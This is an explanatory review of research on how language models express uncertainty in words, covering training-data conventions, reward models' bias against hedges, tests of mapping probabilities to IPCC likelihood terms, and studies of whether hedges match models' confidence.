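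Ulmer and colleagues also compared the markers in these texts with those in six commercial models' answers to exam questions. Markers common in the texts tended to be common in the answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This is modest evidence that the models copied the habits of their training data. The researchers did not know whether the models had trained on these texts, and a correlation could arise anyway because "may" is more common than "purportedly" in almost any English text. The correlations also compare only the relative popularity of markers, so they do not explain why a model uses more or fewer of them overall.

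In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) could better isolate the effect of training text because they studied small models trained only to predict text, with no later training on people's preferences. They compared a model they had trained themselves, entirely on Classical Chinese, with the English GPT-2 models, trained on web pages, and with Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and other web text.

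The Classical Chinese model expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of questions and in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, though a careful writer would hedge more on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers attributed this to a convention in the old texts, in which an official may say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model had apparently learned to profess ignorance as a polite way to begin. The English models expressed uncertainty about 4% of the time for both kinds of questions, and the Japanese models almost never did.

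Chen and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that the conventions of the training data entirely determine how often these models express uncertainty. The models differ in language as well as in training text, and each language needed its own list of markers. The Japanese test had only ten questions. The difference for the Classical Chinese model comes from seven snapshots of one training run, which are not independent, and the researchers call it suggestive. A cleaner experiment would train two identical models in the same language, one on encyclopedia articles and one on letters or debates. Still, the polite minister shows how a model can learn to sound humble without learning when to be unsure. Whether larger models hedge more when they are less confident is a separate question.

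Models also seem to pick up social conventions. Ulmer and colleagues asked the six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined situations. The prompt let the models express their confidence in words, as a percentage or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed some uncertainty, and often used both words and numbers. In a neutral setting, most models used only one of these forms or neither. Because the questions were the same, the extra caution must have come from the role.

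### What raters and reward models prefer

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example answers and then on preferences. People or other models choose the better of two answers, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict these choices. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedged answers, the language model learns to avoid hedges, even when hedges are warranted.

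The example answers may already favour confident language, but the evidence is weak. In three of the four collections that Ulmer and colleagues examined, expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt. However, their list of certainty markers includes "should", "will" and even "likely", so "prices will likely fall" would count as two expressions of certainty.

The evidence about preferences is stronger. Zhou and colleagues gave an open-source reward model the question "What is the capital of X?" for various countries, along with openings such as "I think it's". The model scored plain statements highest, with an average of 4.03, followed by emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

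The human ratings behind that reward model show a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The difference was statistically significant, but it does not prove that raters dislike hedges. People and models may hedge more when they know less, and raters may have rejected those answers for being worse.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. OpenAI's original GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers used more hedges than boosters, while a version trained on preferences used more boosters than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same reversal from its base version to its chat version. This suggests that preference training caused the shift, although successive versions of a commercial model can differ in other ways.

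*One Bias After Another* (2026) compares right and wrong answers with and without expressions of uncertainty, which largely avoids the problem of hedged answers being worse. Every reward model in the study scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Training a language model on such scores would teach it to sound sure even when it is wrong.

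Recent language models show a similar bias when they act as judges. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed rewritten versions of 504 research papers. All three gave lower scores when the researchers added hedges to a confidently worded version. But adding boosters to a heavily hedged version also lowered the scores, so the models were not simply rewarding confidence. If developers use such models to rate training answers, they could pass the bias against hedges on to later models.

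In some preference data, the preferred answers contain more hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined answers to questions about images. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI vision model, had rated the answers. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to" and "appear to be" occurred 381 times in the preferred answers and 206 times in the rejected ones. Hedging may seem more reasonable when describing a blurry photograph than when naming a capital city.

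Preference training could therefore increase or reduce hedging in a market outlook, depending on which tasks and raters the developer used. It might also change the kind of caution a model expresses. A rater could mark down "I'm not sure rates will fall" but approve of "the outlook is complex, but rates will fall", because the second sounds thoughtful and gives a definite answer. Training on such choices would produce models that use few hedges and many performed phrases, but nobody seems to have checked whether raters prefer these phrases.

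## Putting a known probability into words

When a model drafts an assessment or an essay, nobody knows what probability its words are meant to express. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model a probability and asking only for the word, so that a bad forecast can't be the reason for a badly chosen word. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models this way in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 described likelihood well, but all nine models scored poorly at describing how precise a prediction was, though the test itself probably accounts for some of those poor scores.

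### One hundred predictions

In the experiment, another program has supposedly made the forecast, and the language model only has to explain it. Such programs often produce many estimates instead of one. Suppose a program makes 100 estimates of the chance of a catastrophic flood in a region next year. The likelihood is the value they cluster around, say 45%, and the spread is how far they scatter. The prediction is less certain if most estimates lie between 31% and 59% than if most lie between 42% and 48%, although 45% is the best single figure in both cases.

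The researchers drew these estimates from beta distributions, which are curves confined to the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers determine the shape of each curve. The first is the mode, or most probable value, and the researchers used ten modes from 5% to 95%. The second, *k*, works like the number of past observations behind a prediction, so a higher *k* makes the curve narrower. They used ten values of *k* from 50 to 950. Pairing each mode with each *k* gave 100 predictions.

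Each prompt listed 100 estimates from one prediction and told the model to choose one term from each of two lists. The first list runs from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The second describes uncertainty with the terms "completely certain", "highly certain", "somewhat certain", "somewhat uncertain", "considerably uncertain", "highly uncertain" and "completely uncertain". Each prediction concerned floods, cancer, severe allergic reactions to a drug, a bet, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights.

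Each model answered every prompt ten times at each of ten temperature settings, which control how random the output is, giving about 60,000 answers per model. Seven were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GPT-4.1 mini is a small commercial model, so GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial model.

### The climate panel's scale

The seven likelihood terms come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The table below gives each term's definition from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The last column lists the modes in the experiment for which each term is the most specific correct choice.

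| Term | Probability | Modes in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | None |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 75%, 85% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15%, 25% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | None |

These ranges overlap, unlike the grades in Directive 203, where "likely" stops at 80%. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the more informative term. The guidance also says that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, and that when the evidence supports a numerical range, such as 90–95%, it is better than any of the terms.

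Like Directive 203, the IPCC's guidance separates confidence from likelihood. It grades confidence at five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics found that the IPCC used its uncertainty language inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

No comparable standard exists for the experiment's uncertainty terms. The IPCC's guidance, for instance, contains no threshold for how widely estimates must scatter before a prediction is "somewhat uncertain".

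### How the scoring works

For their main score, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues checked whether each model used the terms in the right order, so that predictions it called "likely" had higher modes than those it called "unlikely". They did not use the IPCC's ranges for this score.

Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for predictions of 25% and 65% and "likely" for predictions of 55% and 75%. Pairing each "unlikely" prediction with each "likely" one gives four pairs. Three are in the right order, but the fourth is not because the model called 65% "unlikely" and 55% "likely". The score so far is 3/4, or 0.75. Ties count as half, and a model that chose terms at random would average 0.5.

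The researchers then reduced the score of any model that left terms unused, because a model could otherwise score well by using only "unlikely" and "likely", which are easy to keep in order. The main version of this penalty multiplies the score by the logarithm of the number of terms used, divided by the logarithm of the number available. With two of seven terms, the factor is log 2 / log 7, or about 0.36, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.27.

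The penalty is severe, however. A model with a perfect order scores 0.56 if it uses only three terms and 0.83 if it uses five. As the table above shows, a model that followed the IPCC's definitions exactly would use five terms, because no prediction in the experiment is below 5% or above 95%. It would therefore score 0.83 despite making no mistakes. To score higher, it would have to call a prediction "virtually certain" when the IPCC would not.

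The researchers also measured consistency, the share of matching pairs among a model's repeated answers. If a model answers "likely" eight times and "very likely" twice, 29 of the 45 possible pairs match, so its consistency is 0.64. A model that calls every flood "likely" is perfectly consistent, but the penalty reduces its ordering score to zero.

### Likelihood

The table shows the average scores.

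| Model | Likelihood order | Uncertainty order | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
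| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4 chose the same term every time it saw the same prediction, and its terms rose in distinct steps as the mode increased. The subject made almost no difference to its scores but affected the other models' scores irregularly. High-stakes subjects, such as cancer, did not consistently raise or lower the scores.

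DeepSeek R1 7B had the lowest ordering score for likelihood but a consistency of 0.96. A user who asked it the same question several times would get the same answer and might well conclude that the model was reliable.

Higher temperatures slightly improved the ordering scores of most models but made the models much less consistent. The improvement may be partly an artefact of the penalty, because more random answers include more of the seven terms, which raises the score even if the model is no better at telling a high probability from a low one.

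Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' choices with published probability ranges for each term, including the IPCC's, using the midpoint of each range as the term's value. GPT-5.4's mean absolute error was 8 percentage points, which is close to the lowest possible. With the IPCC's midpoints, even the best choices would give an error of about 6 percentage points, because seven terms cannot match ten probabilities exactly.

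Seven of the other models had errors between 0.24 and 0.41. Answering "about as likely as not" to every prediction would have given an error of about 0.25, so most of these models were no better than that, and some were far worse.

All nine models tended to overstate likelihood, but GPT-5.4 did so by only one percentage point on average. Larger errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. GPT-5.4 used all seven terms, so it must have called some prediction of 95% or less "virtually certain" and some prediction of 5% or more "exceptionally unlikely". By the IPCC's definitions, the first overstates the likelihood and the second understates it. A flood with a 5% chance each year should happen about once in 20 years, while an "exceptionally unlikely" one should happen at most once in a century. This is a serious mistake for a town deciding whether to build a flood wall, even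 though it adds only a few points to the average error.

### Uncertainty

No model scored above 0.40 for its uncertainty terms. The models kept to a few moderate terms regardless of the spread, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", and none used all seven.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words rather than in the statistics. To test whether the models had trouble working out the spread from a list of 100 numbers, they put the mode and *k* in the prompt. No model improved, several of the smaller ones got slightly worse, and GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same.

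This is convincing for likelihood, since a model that has been told "0.85" has nothing left to calculate. It is less convincing for uncertainty, because a *k* of 450 has no obvious everyday meaning, and someone who knew the formula would still have to decide whether to call it "highly certain" or "somewhat certain".

The predictions were also all fairly precise. The widest distribution, for the flood forecast, has a standard deviation of about 0.07, with most estimates between 31% and 59%. The narrowest has a standard deviation of 0.007. In at least 70 of the 100 predictions it is below 0.03, so most estimates fall within 6 points of the centre. If a program had no information and scattered its estimates evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard deviation would be 0.29. No prediction comes close to that, so it is hard to see which one should have been "completely uncertain".

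Each prompt contained only one prediction, so it gave no indication that a standard deviation of 0.07 was the widest in the test. Calling every prediction "somewhat certain" is therefore defensible, but it would score zero. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may count against models that avoid extreme words for good reason. Still, the widest distribution is ten times as wide as the narrowest, and a report that describes both with the same phrase omits information that a reader might want.

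Using *k* as the measure of uncertainty causes another problem, because the spread also depends on the mode. A prediction with a mode of 5% and a *k* of 50 has a standard deviation of 0.035, while one with a mode of 45% and a *k* of 150 has a standard deviation of 0.040. The main score treats the first prediction as less certain, although its estimates are closer together.

When the researchers ranked the predictions by variance (the square of the standard deviation) instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, Qwen3 32B's from 0.33 to 0.54 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.23 to 0.46. These changes are large, given that both rankings are meant to measure the same thing. If GPT-5.4 used four of the seven terms in a typical run, the penalty would cap its score at 0.71. Its scores would then mean that it ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly by variance, but only about 52% by *k*, which is hardly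 better than chance.

The wording of the task might also explain why variance fits the answers better. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix defines uncertainty as that of the predicted risk, but the ten paraphrased instructions there refer to the event itself, for example "how uncertain the event is". If 100 estimates of a flood all lie close to 50%, the prediction is precise, but the flood itself is as uncertain as it could be. A model that rated the event's uncertainty would choose "uncertain" terms for modes near 50%. Variance is also highest there for any given *k*, so the model would beat chance when scored by variance but not when scored by *k*.

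Anyone with the experiment's data could check this by comparing predictions with the same spread but different modes. If "somewhat uncertain" appears mostly near 50%, the models probably answered a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

Shortening the list from seven terms to five did not help. No model scored above 0.24 for uncertainty, and GPT-5.4's likelihood score fell from 0.96 to 0.79. The penalty may partly explain this too, because leaving out one of five terms lowers the score more than leaving out one of seven.

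The likelihood result is therefore the more solid of the two. GPT-5.4 can reliably turn a probability into a suitable word, at least away from the extremes, while the small models mostly cannot. The uncertainty result shows that models rarely vary their language with the precision of a forecast, but it doesn't show that the words they chose were wrong.

### What readers make of the official words

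A model that followed the IPCC's scale could still mislead, because most readers do not know the scale. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public in Budescu's research took "very likely" to mean 62% on average, while the IPCC means at least 90%.

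Printing the numerical range next to a probability phrase helps, but most readers in one experiment still did not interpret the phrase as intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma describe the experiment in their SciDev.Net report on the international research. Among people who saw only the IPCC's phrases, 27% understood them as the IPCC intended. Among those who also saw the range in brackets, 40% did.

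When GPT-5.4 explains a forecast to the public, its 8-point error is therefore small compared with the error readers add. If it correctly calls a 95% chance of flooding "very likely" and a resident takes that to mean 62%, a better word will not solve the problem.

### GPT-4 and the word "likely"

Other researchers have reversed the task by giving models the word and asking for the number. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2 and ERNIE-4, from the Chinese company Baidu. They used 17 phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and compared the models' answers with those of 123 people in an earlier survey.

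The models received each phrase in short sentences. For example, they had to give the probability of a launch based on the statement "They will probably launch before us". The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between GPT-4's median answers and those of the people surveyed.

| Phrase | Difference |
|---|---|
| Likely | 15 |
| Probable | 10 |
| Unlikely | 10 |
| We doubt | 10 |
| Little chance | 10 |
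| Highly likely | 0 |
| Almost certain | 0 |
| About even | 0 |

GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17 phrases and GPT-3.5's for 11, so the newer model was no closer to human usage. The journal version appeared in *npj Complexity*. Ballon's April 2026 article from the researchers' institute, *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, puts the number of phrases with significant differences at 13. Kejriwal's February 2026 article, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a reader assumes about 65%.

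The experiment tested only how the models interpreted "likely", so it does not show what probability GPT-4 would use the word for. If GPT-4 also wrote "likely" for a probability of 80%, readers would underestimate that probability by about 15 points.

The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the survey covered the phrases alone while the models judged complete sentences. One sentence was about whether a film festival attracts a large audience, and GPT-4 may have given "likely" a high number partly because that is plausible. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes an earlier study that supports this concern. Models in that study assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when they judged the statement to be true, and this effect was much stronger than in people.

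The language of the prompt also affected the models' answers for some phrases. When Tang and colleagues translated the sentences into Chinese, GPT-4's median for "highly likely" changed by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40. GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" changed by 65. The translation may explain the largest shifts, since the common Chinese verb *huaiyi* can mean "doubt" or "suspect", and "we suspect they will launch before us" suggests almost the opposite of "we doubt they will".

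The published summaries also describe an effect of gender, but the evidence for it looks weaker than they suggest. Ballon writes that answers became less varied when the researchers replaced neutral wording with "he" or "she". But in the 2024 version, the sentences with "he" and "she" were about personal habits, such as taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones were about festivals, airfields and holidays. The subject matter changed along with the pronoun, so either could be the cause. In an article, Kejriwal writes that estimates often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she", but the 2024 version reports no significant difference between the two for nearly all of the phrases.

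Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose probability words to fit data, as Cerda-Mardini and colleagues did two years later. In one example, GPT-4 saw the heights of 20 specimens and had to say how likely it was that another would measure less than 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, so 60% is a reasonable estimate, and both "likely" and "maybe" were among the five choices. GPT-4 did much better than chance overall. But its nearly perfect score on one measure was misleading, because it often gave the same answer to a whole series of questions in which the probability should have risen. Telling it to reason step by step helped on only one of the four measures.

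### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues gave models only the word, to avoid the problem of plausible sentences. They asked 19 models for the probability, from 0 to 100, of an event described as "impossible", "very unlikely", "improbable", "unlikely", "possible", "even chance", "probable", "likely", "very likely", "almost certain" or "certain". Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, including GPT-5.5, three came from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, and the rest were smaller open models. The human figures come from a review that combined 20 studies.

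The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people give this word a number near zero and others a number near 50, so few would choose the average of 37.

For the remaining words, the models' figures were generally too high, for both positive words like "likely" and negative ones like "unlikely". Adding the figures for two opposite words shows the size of this bias. Without it, they would add up to 100, as they would if "likely" meant 70 and "unlikely" meant 30.

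| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely and likely | 85.0 | 95.7 | 5.4 |
| Improbable and probable | 84.0 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93.0 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Impossible and certain | 98.0 | 99.9 | 1.0 |

These differences are much smaller than the 15 points that Tang and colleagues found for GPT-4 and "likely". The newer models may be closer to people, or the gap may be smaller because the words were judged without sentences. The human figures are also old, and usage may have changed since.

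The bias seemed slightly larger for negative words, by 2.1 points on average, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers. If the difference is real, a reader who sees "side effects are unlikely" will infer a lower risk than the probability the model assigns to the word. An average gap of about 5 points is still small compared with the disagreement among readers, who differed by 50 points or more on some forecasts in the US intelligence reports.

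Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers vary less between attempts, but it made different models' answers differ more from one another and did not remove the bias. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, once gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% in one attempt because it had estimated how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

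### From number to word and back

A model could interpret words as people do and still use them differently when it writes. Petridis and colleagues tested whether each model's use of words matches its own interpretation of them. They gave the model a number, asked for a word, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number the word represents. If a model describes 70 as "likely" and later interprets "likely" as 76, the error is 6 points.

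GPT-5.5 had the smallest average error, at 4.5 points, followed by GPT-5 at 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at 5.0. The best Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, had an error of 6.0. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses ten different words cannot recover a hundred numbers from them. GPT-5.4 picked almost the same word each time it saw the same number, which fits its perfect consistency in the flood experiment.

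Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average error of 15.0 points. Four models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had errors above 26, which is worse than the error of about 25 from answering 50 every time. Mistral 7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Small models like these should probably not be used to put risk estimates into words.

The result makes it more plausible that the large models write "likely" for roughly the same probabilities they assign to the word when they read it. It does not show that they do so in a full report, where the model has to estimate the probability itself and isn't asked for a single word.

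### Values fitted to right and wrong answers

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap, which needs a different interpretation. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, they collected human values for 115 uncertainty phrases from earlier research and compared some of them with values for GPT-4o. The value for "very likely" was 85% for people and 36% for GPT-4o. For "likely", the figures were 66% and 0%.

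Duan and colleagues calculated these numbers from GPT-4o's answers to science questions, rather than asking the model for them. They had it answer using phrases from their list, and then found the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answer was right. A value of 0% for "likely" therefore means that the answers in which GPT-4o wrote "likely" tended to be wrong, not that GPT-4o interprets the word as "impossible".

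Even that is doubtful for individual phrases. "Confident", "positive" and "sure" have exactly the same fitted value for GPT-4o, and so do "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely", which suggests that there was little data on each phrase. The researchers fitted the values on 300 questions per dataset, so a phrase that GPT-4o rarely used could get an extreme value from a few mistakes.

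## Whether a hedge reflects the model's own confidence

When researchers give a model a probability and ask for a word to express it, they can compare the two directly. But if a model writes "the merger will probably go through" in free text, neither the prompt nor the text shows whether its confidence was 55% or 95%. Researchers must estimate that confidence separately to judge whether the hedge reflects it, and their results depend a good deal on how they make the estimate.

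### Estimating a model's confidence

The most common way to measure a model's confidence is repeated sampling. Researchers ask the same question ten or twenty times, with some randomness in the output, and count how many of the other answers contradict the first. If a model names Woody Allen as the director of the film *Anything Else*, and three of ten further answers name someone else, its sampled confidence is 70%. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, so sampled confidence can be 100% for a wrong answer.

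Token probabilities take less computation than repeated sampling because they need only one answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, so in a multiple-choice test the probability of the letter "B" is a direct measure of its confidence in option B. Terranova and colleagues compared this method with others in 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They measured each method's expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. Letter probabilities had the smallest error, followed by repeated sampling, then hedges that the researchers converted into numbers using people's judgements. Percentages stated by the models had the largest error, and they tended to be multiples of five, such as 25% and 75%.

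Token probabilities work less well in free text. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, the average token probability had an error of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges. Both errors are large. Token probabilities no longer did better than hedges because they partly measure fluency. In "the director was Woody Allen", "Allen" is almost certain to follow "Woody" whether or not the answer is right, and predictable tokens like this raise the average.

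Another approach uses the model's record of correct answers instead of its internal confidence. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) define a phrase's marker confidence as the share of answers containing it that are correct. They had GPT-4o answer yes/no questions such as "Can a banana get a virus?" It wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers, of which 20 were correct, so the phrase's marker confidence was 64.5%. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 79%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing at random.

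Marker confidence is closer to verbal calibration than to faithful hedging, because the figure would be the same however confident GPT-4o had been.

### A private meaning or a shared one

Most readers would probably expect "fairly certain" to mean more than 64.5%. Researchers disagree about whether this gap makes it a bad hedge. Liu, Zong and colleagues argue that a phrase can still be useful if the model always uses it at about the same level of accuracy, because a reader who knows that level can interpret the phrase. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, by Liu and Cohan, applies the same idea to sampled confidence. For example, a model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident would be using the word oddly but consistently.

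Other researchers judge hedges by what people take them to mean. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) compares sampled confidence with published figures for how people interpret each phrase. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) judges a text by the forecasts that readers make from it. Duan and colleagues, who had found a large gap between what people and GPT-4o mean by "very likely", tried both people's meanings and the model's.

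| Study | Whose meaning the hedge has | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zong and colleagues | The model's | Correct answers |
| Liu and Cohan | The model's | Sampled confidence |
| Duan and colleagues | People's and the model's | Correct answers |
| Eikema and colleagues | People's | Sampled confidence |
| Band and colleagues | Readers' | Correct answers |

Hedges in ordinary reports should be judged by their shared meaning. A program can use a model's private meaning of "very likely" if it can look the phrase up in a table for that model, but someone reading a market outlook has no such table and will interpret the phrase in the usual way.

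The shared meaning of a hedge may also differ between languages. When Terranova and colleagues asked people to interpret GPT-5 mini's hedged answers, Italian speakers placed them between 47% and 69% on average, and Japanese speakers between 34% and 60%. Part of this gap may come from the phrases rather than the readers, because the model wrote a separate set in each language and native speakers did not check all of them beforehand.

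A hedging word should reflect a consistent level of confidence across subjects. If a model uses "probably" when it is 60% confident in medicine but 90% confident in geography, no single table can convert the word to a probability, and the word cannot match people's usual reading in both subjects.

### Stability from one task to another

Liu, Zong and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law. They calculated each phrase's marker confidence on one part of a dataset and compared it with the model's accuracy on new questions. The average error was 8.2 percentage points for new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 for questions from other datasets. The percentages the models stated had an error of 16.6 points.

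The researchers write that hedges consistently did better than stated percentages within a dataset, but in their results GPT-4o's error was higher for hedges (8.6 points) than for percentages (7.6 points).

Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's most accurate answers in one subject often did not in another. A phrase's accuracy also tended to follow the model's accuracy on the whole dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. On harder questions, the models apparently kept using the same phrases for answers that were more often wrong, instead of switching to weaker phrases.

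One of the paper's criticisms is less convincing. Only four of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a common phrase that marked answers that were right less than 10% of the time, and the researchers treat this as a failure to express uncertainty. But a model that knows its answer to a yes/no question has a 10% chance of being right should give the opposite answer, so very low values make sense only for questions with many possible answers.

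Liu and Cohan replaced accuracy with sampled confidence and tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the sampled confidence of the sentences containing it. They then calculated seven measures of stability, shown here for three of the models.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the same dataset | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Average error on other datasets | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
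| Variation of one phrase across datasets | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Variation between phrases within a dataset | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Rank correlation of phrases across datasets | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of a phrase's confidence with accuracy on the dataset | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of a phrase's confidence with faithfulness, as people read the phrases | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.11 |

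The two rows on variation give the standard deviation divided by the mean. A low figure is good across datasets, where it means that a phrase goes with similar confidence in each one, but bad within a dataset, where it means that different phrases go with nearly the same confidence.

GPT-5's average error more than doubled on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much more stable, but this may be only because its phrases all correspond to similar levels of confidence. If they averaged 90% confidence, a variation of 0.08 would mean that they typically differed from that average by only about 7 points. A reader could then predict the model's confidence fairly well without looking at the phrase.

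Liu and Cohan reply that sampled confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, so the models had different levels of confidence to express. But one sentence at each extreme would produce that range. If nearly all of a model's answers were consistent across samples, the average sampled confidence for each phrase would be similar, however well the model chose its phrases.

The high rank correlations in the table are also misleading, because the researchers counted having no hedge as one of the phrases. When they left out that category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at about 0.78 for the small Qwen3 1.7B. So most of the models distinguished hedged statements from unhedged ones much more reliably than they distinguished "probably" from "possibly".

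Duan and colleagues found that a model's hedges can help to detect its mistakes even when the model uses them differently from people. They converted the hedges in new answers into numbers, first using the values people assign to those hedges and then using values fitted to the model's past answers, and checked whether wrong answers got lower numbers. The values from people did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The fitted values raised it to about 0.60.

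The values fitted to one model also worked to some extent on another, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72. This test used a single set of science questions, so it shows that models share some habits within a subject, but it doesn't show that the values would hold in law or finance.

### Scoring faithfulness

Eikema and colleagues test remedies using a score for faithful hedging from earlier work, called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A language model rates how certain each statement sounds, based on how people interpret the phrases. The statement's score is 1 minus the gap between that rating and the sampled confidence of the model that wrote it. If a model with 70% confidence writes "it is quite likely", which counts as about 75%, the score is 0.95. If it makes a flat statement, which counts as 100%, the score is 0.70.

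The researchers then sort the answers into ten groups by sampled confidence and give each group equal weight, so a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Without this step, such a model could score well if it was nearly always confident.

A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5 only if it always sounds certain, although Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of such a model without this condition. If the model ended every answer with "the chances are about even", its wording would be 25 percentage points away from its confidence on average, and it would score about 0.75. Scores in the 0.70s therefore do not prove that a model varies its hedges with its confidence. Researchers also need to check whether the hedges differ between confident and unconfident answers.

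### Asking for hedges

Models often leave out hedges by default, perhaps because of their preference training, and the simplest remedy is to ask for them. In *MetaFaith* (2025), simply asking for expressions of uncertainty gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a faithfulness score of 0.60. Prompts that also described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty raised the score to as much as 0.73, and removing that description lowered it again.

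*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces a prompt of this kind, which lists 17 phrases with a number for each, including 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.71 for "likely" and 0.68 for "probable". A model may be able to follow such a list, but readers are unlikely to notice that "likely" is meant to express slightly more confidence than "probable".

A score of 0.73 is slightly below what a model would get by calling everything an even chance. In the stability study, Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four models, and the variation between phrases fell in all of them, for example from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt may have made the wording more cautious overall without making it more informative.

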